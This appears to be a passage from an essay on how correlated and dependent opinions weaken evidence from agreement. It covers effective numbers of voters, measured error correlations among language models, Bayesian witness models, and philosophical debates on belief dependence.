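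Suppose instead that competence is 0.76 on half of the problems and 0.52 on the other half. Average competence is again 0.64, the correlation is again 0.0625 and the effective number is again at most 16. But competence never drops below one half, so a large enough majority is almost always right. Two crowds with the same size, average competence and correlation can therefore have accuracy ceilings of 80 and 100 percent. Telling them apart requires knowing whether their shared errors only make a question harder or push most people to the wrong answer.

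Krishna Ladha, a political economist, proved in 1992 that a majority is still more reliable than a single voter if the average correlation is low enough. His condition amounts to requiring an effective number greater than [*p*/(*p* − 0.5)]². At a competence of 0.7 this is 12.25, so a crowd with a correlation of 0.05 meets the condition once it has 31 members, while a crowd with a correlation of 0.2 cannot meet it at any size. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The group that faces 80 percent easy problems fails it, but its majority is still 16 points more accurate than a single voter.

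### What diverse sources add

Since dependence comes from common causes, a new voter adds most when she relies on different causes from those who have already voted. Suppose that the errors of any two volcanologists who use the same method, either reading seismographs or measuring gas from the crater, have a correlation of 0.5, and that errors in one method are independent of errors in the other. Then a thousand seismograph readers are worth about two independent opinions, while four people, two from each method, are worth about 2.7.

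A less accurate expert can also add more than a more accurate one. Adding an eleventh seismograph reader to a group of ten raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83. Adding a gas expert whose errors have twice the variance raises it by 0.5, about thirty times as much, if her estimate is weighted by its accuracy.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) applies this advice beyond panels of people, to programs that search data for causes and effects and then vote on their findings. The programs all use the same data and many use similar tests, so the paper recommends combining programs of different types. It also suggests that consulting a human expert diversifies the group far more than adding another program would.

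The effective number measures only how much of a group's information is redundant, not how competent its members are. Ten independent people who know nothing about volcanoes have an effective number of ten, but their diversity doesn't make up for their lack of knowledge.

### Language models as a measured case

Researchers can rarely measure how correlated human experts' errors are, because few experts answer the same long list of questions with known answers. This is much easier to measure for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a researcher can put the same thousand questions to all of them in an afternoon. Developers train these models on large, overlapping collections of text.

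Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On some tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Errors were more alike among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design.

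Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such correlations affect a vote. Nine models from seven developers were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent voters of the same skill.

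The majority was right on 72.0 percent of these questions, while independent voters would have reached about 94 percent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel, 84.2 percent to 77.7 percent and 91.2 percent to 88.7 percent. Some questions are harder for everyone, which is also a common cause, but differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the majority and independent voters in each of the three sets.

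Kohli estimated by the same measure that ten human labellers were worth between four and six independent ones. The comparison favours people, because any mistake most of them made counted as the correct answer. Still, the nine models were worth only about two independent votes on another test, whose fixed answers didn't depend on a human majority. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

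Kohli's models date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Later models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses to a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as closely correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Kohli also found only a small difference, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer are substantially more alike.

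Common training data is the obvious explanation, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Hossain and colleagues tested one alternative, that models become alike when developers fine-tune them to prefer responses that people or other models rate highly. When they fine-tuned three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Their results also show that the effective number is a poor guide to accuracy. A panel of ten judges built from small, weak models had an effective number of 3.75, but its majority was right only 60 percent of the time (counting ties as wrong). The three strong models had an effective number of 1.4 and a majority that was right 93 percent of the time. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The added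 diversity helped, but the three strongest models did better on their own.

All these measurements need questions with known answers, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a question whose answer nobody knows. He asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question comes word for word from the AI Impacts survey, which polls researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

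The models' median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The 1,321 researchers who answered the question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23.0 among the researchers.

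The close agreement among the 241 answers is weak evidence that they are accurate. If the answers were independent and had no common bias, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 points. But suppose that each model's answer is the sum of the true probability, an error that all the models share and a small private error. The differences between the answers then depend only on the private errors, so the spread would be the same whether the shared error was five points or forty.

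Kauk says the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. In 18 percent of cases, the model's short explanation mentioned surveys, polls, experts, forecasters or the like. That figure comes from a word search and only roughly indicates where the answers came from, because a model can repeat a published estimate without mentioning it, or mention experts without relying on them. Kauk also used a single English prompt, and he cautions that the question and published answers to it may have been in the models' training data.

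More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Newer models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released from 5 March 2026 onwards and 5.5 for older ones. Kauk considers whether newer models are beginning to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but more overlap in training data, including published estimates of the risk, would also bring their estimates closer together. He suggests testing between the two explanations by withholding those published estimates from a model's training data and then asking it the question again.

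## How partly reliable witnesses corroborate each other

Calculating an effective number of opinions requires knowing how often people err together. A listener who hears two strangers say the same thing doesn't know this, so she has to judge from what they say both whether it is true and whether they are reliable. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model this problem in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They developed the model for scientific instruments that may or may not work, and used it again in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, but it applies just as well to human witnesses.

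### What a second report adds

In the model, the listener doesn't know whether a witness is reliable. With probability *r* the witness is reliable and says only what is true. Otherwise her answer has no connection with the facts, and she says yes with probability *a* whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is true, a yes can come from a reliable witness or from an unreliable one who happens to say yes. If it is false, a yes can come only from an unreliable witness. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

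likelihood ratio of one yes = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose each witness has a probability *r* = 0.5 of being reliable, and an unreliable witness says yes with probability *a* = 0.1 whether or not the claim is true. One yes then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.55/0.05, or 11, and two independent yeses multiply them by 121. A second yes copied from the first adds nothing. If *a* is 0.5, one yes multiplies the odds by only 3 and two independent yeses by 9. The witnesses are equally likely to be reliable in both cases, but a yes is stronger evidence when *a* is low because an unreliable witness is less likely to say it by accident, and two unreliable witnesses are even less likely to both do so.

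Specific answers tend to have a low *a*. Suppose the police ask who committed a burglary and unreliable witnesses name a suspect at random. A guesser names any particular suspect half the time if there are two suspects, but only one time in a hundred if there are a hundred. The table gives the probability that the accused man is guilty, assuming every suspect was equally likely to be guilty beforehand and *r* is 0.5.

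| Suspects | One witness names him | Two independent witnesses name him |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

A longer list of suspects weakens a single accusation, because a guess is less likely to be right, but strengthens two matching accusations, because two guessers would hardly ever pick the same name. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make an initially less plausible report more believable than a more plausible one.

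Erik Olsson objected to a claim he attributed to L. Jonathan Cohen, that the agreement of two witnesses is more convincing the less probable their story is. Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues defended Cohen, and Olsson replied that their defence failed. In the model, the claim holds only if *a* falls along with the prior probability of the story. If *a* stays at 0.1 while the prior probability drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the listener's probability for the story after two matching reports drops from 0.93 to 0.55.

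Unreliable witnesses may also favour one wrong answer. Suppose one of the hundred suspects is a notorious burglar and half of all unreliable witnesses would name him. Two independent accusations against him then raise the probability of his guilt to only about 0.08, even though there are still a hundred suspects. Agreement on a detail is therefore strong evidence only if people who knew nothing would have been unlikely to come up with it.

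### What agreement reveals about the witnesses

Agreement also changes how much the listener should trust the witnesses. Suppose she starts at even odds, and *r* and *a* are both 0.5. One yes does not affect her trust in the witness, because reliable and unreliable witnesses are equally likely to say yes. When a second, independent witness agrees, the probability that the first is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the second is more likely to agree with a reliable witness than with an unreliable one.

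The effect is greater for strange claims. A shepherd says he has seen lava in a valley where it appears about once in a hundred years, and an unreliable shepherd would tell such a story one time in ten. If his chance of being reliable was 0.5, his report lowers it to 0.09 and raises the probability of lava from 0.01 to 0.10. If a second shepherd, whose chance of being reliable was also 0.5, independently says the same, the probability of lava rises to 0.55 and the first shepherd's chance of being reliable returns to 0.5. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that an improbable report can lower a witness's credibility and still support the claim, and that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the lost credibility. She adds that a report does not lower a witness's credibility if it is improbable only because it is specific, like a report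 of the winning number in a fair lottery.

So far each witness has been reliable or unreliable separately. Two readings of one instrument stand or fall together, and so might two experts who learned the same method from the same teacher. If *r* is now the probability that both are reliable, and unreliable sources still guess afresh each time,

likelihood ratio of two yeses = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*²] / [(1 − *r*)*a*²]

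With *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 101 for two agreeing witnesses who share a source of reliability, against 121 for independent witnesses. With *a* at 0.5, it is 5 against 9. Sharing a source of reliability weakens the evidence in both cases, but less than copying does.

### When repeated evidence beats varied evidence

Most philosophers of science accept the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Bovens and Hartmann prove that it has exceptions. In their model, two yeses from one instrument are better evidence than one yes from each of two independent instruments whenever

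2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 1

Two yeses from one instrument support a hypothesis more than two from separate instruments when *r* and *a* are both low. If both are 0.2, two yeses from one instrument multiply the odds by 7.25, and two from separate instruments by only 5.06. Repetition removes some of the doubt about the single instrument, because one that produced random answers would seldom give two yeses. With two instruments, the listener has to resolve that doubt separately for each. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, the instruments test something that holds 90 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false. Starting from even odds, the repeated reports raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80 and the independent ones raise it to 0.77.

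The exception depends on the assumption that a bad instrument gives a new random reading each time. A seismograph with a jammed needle always gives the same wrong reading, so its second reading adds no more evidence than a copied report would. Human experts' errors usually repeat in the same way. An economist who relies on a mistaken theory will reach the same wrong forecast when she rechecks the figures, so asking her twice provides little evidence about whether the theory is sound.

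A second favourable result can even lower confidence in a hypothesis if it comes from a different test using the same instrument. Suppose each of two rare signs occurs independently before 30 percent of eruptions and in 1 percent of quiet years. One monitoring station looks for both. It works with probability 0.8, and if it is broken it reports any given sign 90 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, a report of one sign raises the probability of an eruption to 0.69, but a report of the second lowers it to 0.59. The two reports together reduce the probability that the station works from 0.8 to 0.18, because both signs appear before only 9 percent of eruptions, whereas a broken station reports both 81 percent of the time.

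### Stories that fit together

Witnesses usually report different pieces of a story, and the listener believes the story more readily if the pieces fit. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, have built a theory of knowledge on this habit. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), imagine a murder inquiry. One source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit adds no support if the three invented the story together, or if all of them saw only the jacket and two inferred the rest. Bovens and Hartmann therefore assume that each source observed the fact she reports and did not rely on the others.

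The sources must also have some credibility of their own. If *r* is zero in the witness model, every yes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so agreement provides no evidence. Some philosophers have taken this result as a refutation of coherentism. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* accepts the result but argues that coherent beliefs could still be more likely to be true.

Even when sources are credible and independent, a more coherent story can be less probable. In a version of another example by Bovens and Hartmann, the police are looking for a body somewhere in Tokyo, divided into 100 equally likely squares. Each witness is five times as likely to report an area if the body is in it as if it isn't. If both witnesses name the same single square, their reports fit perfectly, but the probability that the body is there is only 0.20. If one names squares 1 to 50 and the other squares 26 to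 75, the reports fit much less well, but the probability that the body is in the overlap is 0.69, because the overlap was 25 times as probable as a single square to begin with.

That comparison may seem unfair because the two stories did not start out equally probable, so the next example uses two that did. Three sources each report one item, and the table gives the listener's prior probability that none, one, two or all three of the items are false.

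| False items | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Story B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

If a source is ten times as likely to report an item when it is true as when it is false, a possibility's weight is divided by ten for each item that is false in it. Story A then has a probability of 0.61 and story B 0.65. If a source is only twice as likely to report a true item, story A has a probability of 0.17 and story B 0.15. Good sources rarely make a mistake, so the main alternative to the whole story being true is that one item is false, which is more likely for A. Poor sources often make two mistakes, which lowers B's probability more than A's. So whichever story a coherentist ranks as more coherent is less probable than the other at one of these levels of reliability.

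Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some pairs of stories cannot be ranked by coherence. When one story does rank above another at every level of reliability, its coherence is a reason to believe it, other things being equal. Olsson also proved an impossibility result. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, groups both results with earlier work by Michael Huemer and reports that many people take them to show that coherentism is untenable. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that coherentists can still resist this conclusion in several ways.

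### Unanimity that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that witnesses who all identify the same man can lose credibility for the same reason as the monitoring station, whose reports were too favourable. Its example is a police line-up of six people, from which each witness tries to pick out the culprit. In the earlier experiment that supplied the error rates, 48 percent of witnesses failed to identify the culprit when he was present, and 80 percent picked somebody when he was absent. Each witness therefore identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.52. An innocent suspect is picked with probability 0.133, if witnesses choose at random among the six when the culprit is absent.

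Gunn and colleagues then add a small chance that the police ran the line-up badly, for instance by choosing other people who look nothing like the witnesses' description. In a badly run line-up, every witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not he is guilty. The table gives the probability that the suspect is guilty when all the witnesses identify him, assuming he was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand.

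| Witnesses, all identifying him | No chance of bias | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.585 |

If there is a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95 percent. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten are worse evidence than three. Ten witnesses in a fair line-up would all identify a guilty man only about once in 700 times, whereas in a biased one they would all pick the suspect 35 percent of the time. That difference more than outweighs a 1 percent initial probability of bias. Some disagreement would be reassuring, because it suggests the line-up was fair. If only five of the ten witnesses identified the suspect, the probability of his guilt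 would be 0.98, even with a 1 percent chance of bias.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second yes about the same claim never lowers confidence, because a working instrument is always right and can give any number of correct yeses in a row. Honest witnesses at a line-up are right only about half the time, so a long run of identical identifications is more likely to come from a biased line-up. If each honest witness were right 99 percent of the time, ten identifications would give a probability of guilt above 0.99, even with a 1 percent chance of bias. Unanimity is therefore suspicious when competent people would be expected to differ, but not when the question is easy. An even split among supposedly good judges is suspicious for a similar reason, because good judges would rarely divide evenly.

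Gunn and colleagues find the same insight in ancient Jewish law. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant whom every judge found guilty. Gunn and colleagues borrow error rates from a study of modern juries and assume that a biased trial makes each judge vote guilty 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent of trials are biased, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.59 after a unanimous guilty vote and 0.99 after a vote of 20 to 3 for guilt. They caution that the judges talked to one another, so their votes were not independent.

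The size of the drop depends on how bias affects the identifications. Gunn and colleagues treat a line-up as either fair or badly biased, but real line-ups can be slightly biased, or biased for only some of the witnesses. If a biased line-up still picked out guilty men a little more often than innocent ones, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as more witnesses came forward. Gunn and colleagues suspect that a 1 percent chance of bias is too low for real police work.

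### Networks for dependent testimony

The same rule applies to all these cases. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, recommends working out the likelihood ratio of each new opinion given the opinions already heard. Multiplying these ratios gives the correct combined ratio for any kind of dependence, but they are hard to find when many people have influenced one another.

Bayesian networks break the task into smaller pieces. A network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain matter, such as whether a storm is coming or what a friend says, and an arrow from each node to those it directly influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Where there is no arrow, the observer can leave out many probabilities. The psychologists Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) use such networks in *The problem of dependency* to distinguish three situations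 that can look alike to an outside observer: sources who saw the same evidence, sources who conferred, and sources with a common background that affects their reliability.

In one example, two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that there will be a storm tomorrow, and forecasts are right 80 percent of the time. Starting from 50 percent, Alex's report raises the probability of a storm to 68 percent. Jessie's raises it to 82 percent if she heard a different, independent forecast, but only to 76 percent if both heard the same one. These figures fit friends who each pass on a forecast correctly 80 percent of the time. When both heard the same forecast, Jessie's report still helps because it raises the probability that Alex remembered the forecast correctly. But even a thousand friends who had all heard the same forecast could not raise the probability of a storm above 80 percent, because they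 could only establish what the forecast was.

Pilditch and colleagues describe cases where dependent sources are more informative than independent ones, such as repeated readings from one instrument, and report that people often fail to recognise such cases. When sources confer, whether they then agree or disagree can also change the effect of their dependence.

Pilditch and colleagues argue that the method fails once news passes through a third person. Suppose the listener hears only from Danny, who has spoken to both Alex and Jessie. Danny has a 70 percent chance of reporting a storm if both told him one was coming, 30 percent if both denied it, and 50 percent if they disagreed. Pilditch and colleagues find that his report should change the listener's belief by the same amount whether his friends heard one forecast or two. They attribute this to the fact that these percentages don't depend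 on where his friends got their information.

That explanation is too strong, because the equality comes from the symmetry of this particular table. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would make a storm 82 percent likely with two forecasts and 76 percent likely with one, the same as if the listener had heard both friends herself. A network can therefore carry dependence through an intermediary. But their broader objection still holds, because the observer has to know how Danny turns what he hears into what he says, and the network cannot show how he ought to do it.

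Larger groups add practical obstacles. Drawing the arrows requires knowing who talked to whom, exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of nodes grows, and standard networks cannot contain loops, which appear as soon as two people talk to each other. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that speakers can help by saying where their information came from. If Sue, Janice and Steve each say that somebody saw a bear, a listener may count three sightings, but if each says that John saw a bear on Tuesday at ten in the evening, she can count one.

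## When one more agreeing believer adds evidence

The three people who repeat John's story about the bear count as one witness because each would have repeated it whether or not John was right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the same reasoning to people with a claim to expertise. He imagines a guru whose followers slavishly adopt all his opinions. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they believe the same things. But a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about whether it is true from hearing that one follower agrees, or a thousand. By contrast, a model that Lehrer and Wagner published in 1981 gives some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess, so each follower would pull the novice a little further towards the guru's view.

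Goldman's proof uses Bayes's rule. Once the leader has said yes, a follower's yes multiplies the odds by

follower's extra likelihood ratio = (chance that the follower agrees if the claim is true) / (chance that the follower agrees if it is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree whether the leader is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. Goldman points out that someone who agrees with the leader only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, also adds no evidence if that percentage is the same in both cases. He calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

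The follower's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may form his belief independently of the leader, as a second eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does. Or he may hear the leader's reasons, think of objections that the leader never considered, and find that they fail. Either way, he might not have agreed if the leader had been wrong.

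### Followers who sometimes judge alone

Most followers are neither clones nor fully independent. Suppose a leader and a follower both have competence 0.7. The follower copies the leader with probability *c* and otherwise judges alone, with errors that are independent of the leader's. If the leader has said yes, the follower's yes has the likelihood ratio

[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.7] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3]

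The table gives this ratio, the credence of a listener who started at even odds and heard both say yes, and the number of agreeing followers who together provide as much evidence as one independent judge.

| Chance of copying | Follower's extra likelihood ratio | Credence after both agree | Followers worth one independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.75 | about 3 |
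| 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.71 | about 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | no number is enough |

A leader with ten agreeing followers who each copy him 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds by about 3.6. Eleven independent believers would multiply them by about 11,000. Two independent opponents outweigh the leader and his ten followers, because they divide the odds by 5.4. Goldman's example of a minority that deserves more trust comes from the dispute over evolution. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists, partly because he assumes they depend more on their opinion leaders than the scientists do.

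By contrast, a follower who says no when the leader says yes can't have copied, so his no multiplies the odds by 3/7, just as an independent judge's would, no matter how often he usually copies. If nine of the ten followers agree with the leader and one dissents, the eleven opinions together multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

### Followers who choose their leader well

These calculations assume that the listener knows how reliable the leader is. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is "not in general true" and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of this debate, explain that the probabilities in the proof are the listener's own degrees of belief, which can change when she learns who follows whom. Coady's example is a weather forecaster. If several sensible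 people who know his record rely on his forecast, a listener has more reason to trust it, even if none of them could forecast the weather, because they may be good judges of forecasters.

Suppose half of all forecasters are good, with competence 0.9, and half are poor, with competence 0.5. A listener who can't tell whether a forecaster is good or poor should treat the forecaster as having competence 0.7. Her neighbour looks into forecasters' records and relies on 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the poor ones. When she learns that he relies on this forecaster, the probability that the forecaster is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The forecaster's expected competence rises to 0.8, and the likelihood ratio of the forecast rises from 2.33 to 4. The neighbour's reliance multiplies the ratio by about 1.7, even though he hasn't considered the weather himself. If a second neighbour investigates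 separately in the same way and also relies on the forecaster, the ratio rises to 6.1. More neighbours can't raise it above 9, the ratio for a forecaster who is certainly good.

Goldman's formula gives the same answer. If the forecast is right, the forecaster is more likely to be a good one, and the neighbour is more likely to rely on him. The neighbour's chance of agreeing is 0.69 if the forecast is right and 0.40 if it is wrong, which again gives a factor of about 1.7. So Coady's example refutes the principle that copied opinions never add anything, but it doesn't refute the calculation. The neighbour is a non-discriminating reflector only for someone who already knows whether the forecaster is good. If a hundred neighbours trust him because he once won a prize, their trust all rests on that one piece of evidence, so it is no more informative than the prize alone.

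### Lackey's challenge

Elga and Kelly both held that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends wholly on opinions already counted. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Lackey argues that no account of dependence makes this true of epistemic peers. She first distinguishes *partial* dependence, in which a belief rests partly on a source, from *complete* dependence, in which it rests wholly on one. An opinion that is only partially dependent can still add evidence. As Alves and Posselt report her case, two experts separately read the same new book and come to believe its main claim. A novice who hears both has more reason to accept the claim than if she had heard only one, because each expert used her own knowledge of the field to judge the book.

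The remaining case is complete dependence, which Lackey divides into *autonomous* and *non-autonomous* kinds. An autonomous believer assesses how reliable the source is, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. A non-autonomous believer accepts whatever the source tells her, as an infant accepts what its parents say.

Alves and Posselt illustrate autonomous dependence with three food analysts and a man with coeliac disease who fell ill after eating a pizza. Catarina tests a sample and reports traces of gluten, while Daniel tests it and finds none. Abigail never saw the sample, but she listens to both explanations, knows Catarina is competent, and agrees with her. Lackey would say that the man now has more reason to believe there was gluten than if only Catarina had reported it. Abigail's knowledge of food analysis would have stopped her from accepting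 an implausible result, and her trust is evidence of Catarina's competence. Abigail also takes responsibility for the result by asserting it herself. Lackey agrees that a parrot's opinion would add nothing, but says this is because a parrot isn't rational and so isn't a peer. On this view, we don't need a principle about dependence to explain why parroted opinions are worthless.

Abigail's knowledge of the field and her judgment of Catarina are easy to express as likelihood ratios, because both make her more likely to agree when Catarina is right. Her taking responsibility for the claim is harder to express this way, because it is evidence only if she would have been more reluctant to vouch for a false result than for a true one.

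### Agreement that could have been predicted

Barnett defends the principle that Lackey rejects. He first notes that her treatment of parrots works only if peers are rationality peers. A student who copies every answer from a good classmate is the classmate's accuracy peer, and only his dependence on her explains why his answers add no evidence. Barnett doesn't regard this as a refutation, since Lackey states her definition openly. His main counterexample doesn't depend on how peers are defined.

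In one example, Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both rules are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a certain chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should be equally confident in both answers. If Dawn were absent, the onlooker should be 90 percent confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million had applied the strutting rule. This holds even if the millions have never met and each discovered the rule separately and applied it rationally.

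Barnett concludes that the relevant kind of dependence is about what an observer could have expected, not who influenced whom. One belief is *completely dependent* on another if someone who knew the second could have been certain in advance what the first would be. The observer has to set aside what the dependent person concluded, since otherwise every known opinion would count as predictable.

This account explains most of Lackey's cases. Suppose Beth answers five out of six questions correctly, and Chad copies her answer but checks it first, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a right answer. Nobody can be certain that he will agree with her, so his agreement counts as evidence. He is twice as likely to agree when Beth is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement raises the observer's credence in her answer from 0.83 to 0.91. If Chad only investigates how reliable Beth is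 before copying her, his agreement is evidence for an observer who doesn't know the result of the investigation. For an observer who already knows that he found Beth reliable, his copied answer adds nothing further. Barnett points out that Chad's good opinion of Beth would be a reason to trust her answer even if he fell ill and missed the exam.

An opinion can also be unpredictable and still add no evidence to the opinions it is based on. Chad might roll a die and copy Beth's answer unless the die lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is right 72 percent of the time, and nobody can be sure what he will write. But anyone who has seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether the die landed on six. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three independent friends and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times in six, she is right 93 percent of the time,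 more often than any of them. Nobody can be sure of her answer after hearing only one friend's, but it adds no evidence for someone who has heard all three.

Predictable agreement can also be strong evidence. Two independent experts of competence 0.99 agree 98 percent of the time, and the second expert's agreement still multiplies the odds by 99. The follower who copies half the time agrees with his leader only 79 percent of the time, yet his agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.31. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the agreement was if the claim is true than if it is false. Barnett allows for this by defining *complete independence* as conditional independence, and he says that his account broadly agrees with Goldman's.

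Dependence can even make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but have complementary skills, so that they never get the same question wrong. They then agree on two questions in three and are right whenever they agree. Barnett calls this *perverse* dependence, because the two agree less often than independent people of the same skill would. He admits the extreme case is unlikely, but thinks milder versions almost certainly occur.

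Persuasion is the most common case outside an exam room. If Beth's argument convinced Chad, Barnett asks how likely Chad was to accept a good argument from her and how likely he was to accept a bad one. Suppose he would have agreed 90 percent of the time if her conclusion were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. His agreement then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. If Beth is so charming that he would have agreed 90 percent of the time either way, his agreement adds no evidence, even if he sincerely believes that her argument persuaded him.

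### Expected opinions

Mulligan recommends a formula that makes the listener's expectations explicit. Christian Genest and Mark Schervish derived it in 1985:

new credence = old credence + weight × (reported credence − expected credence)

Each person she consults contributes one such term. The expected credence is the average of the credences she thinks that person might report. The weight measures how much independent insight the person has, beyond what she has already taken into account.

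Mulligan applies the formula to three equally successful professional gamblers, each 80 percent confident that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win. Two judge horses by their looks on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system based on past results. The first gambler expects the colleague who shares her method to say 0.8, so his report doesn't change her credence. She might expect only 0.4 from the third gambler, because 0.8 is a very high figure in horse racing. If she gives him a weight of 0.30, his report raises her credence by 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.4), from 0.80 to 0.92. Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that multiplies odds as if everyone were independent. Under that rule, either colleague's report alone would raise her credence to 0.94.

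The follower calculation has the same form if a yes counts as a report of 1 and a no as a report of 0. After the leader's yes, the listener's credence is 0.70, and she expects a follower who copies half the time to say yes with probability 0.79. With a weight of 0.25, his yes raises her credence to 0.75 and his no lowers it to 0.50, which are the correct results. The weight matters as much as the surprise, since Chad's die roll can produce a surprising answer but deserves a weight of zero.

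The formula doesn't determine what weight the listener should use, and Mulligan chose the 0.30 and 0.4 in the racing example only for illustration. He gives a weight of zero to a second weather forecaster who uses the same radar data as the first, even if the second is the better forecaster. In a footnote he withdraws the zero weight for realistic cases, because forecasters can misread the data and need judgment to turn it into a prediction. He says a second opinion deserves some weight whenever one person can check another's work.

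### Two people with the same evidence

Two forecasters who study the same radar data separately are a good test of all these views. They are like two experts who read the same book, or two people who apply the same rule to the same chicken. Suppose the strutting rule is right 90 percent of the time, as before, but each person gets its verdict backwards one time in ten. One person's judgment is then right 82 percent of the time and multiplies the odds by about 4.6. A second person who looks separately and agrees multiplies them by another 1.8, raising the credence to 0.89. Adding a million more people who agree would raise it only to 0.90, the reliability of the rule.

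The table compares the cases. The ratios are for the second opinion in the examples above.

| Case | On Lackey's account | On Barnett's account | Extra likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | Adds nothing, because the copier isn't a peer | Adds nothing | 1 |
| Copies after catching half the errors | Adds | Adds | 2 |
| Copies a source he has checked, result not yet known | Adds | Adds | 1.7 |
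| Copies a source he has checked, result already known | Adds | Adds nothing further | 1 |
| Applies the same rule separately, never slips | Adds | Adds nothing | 1 |
| Applies the same rule separately, sometimes slips | Adds | Adds | 1.8 |

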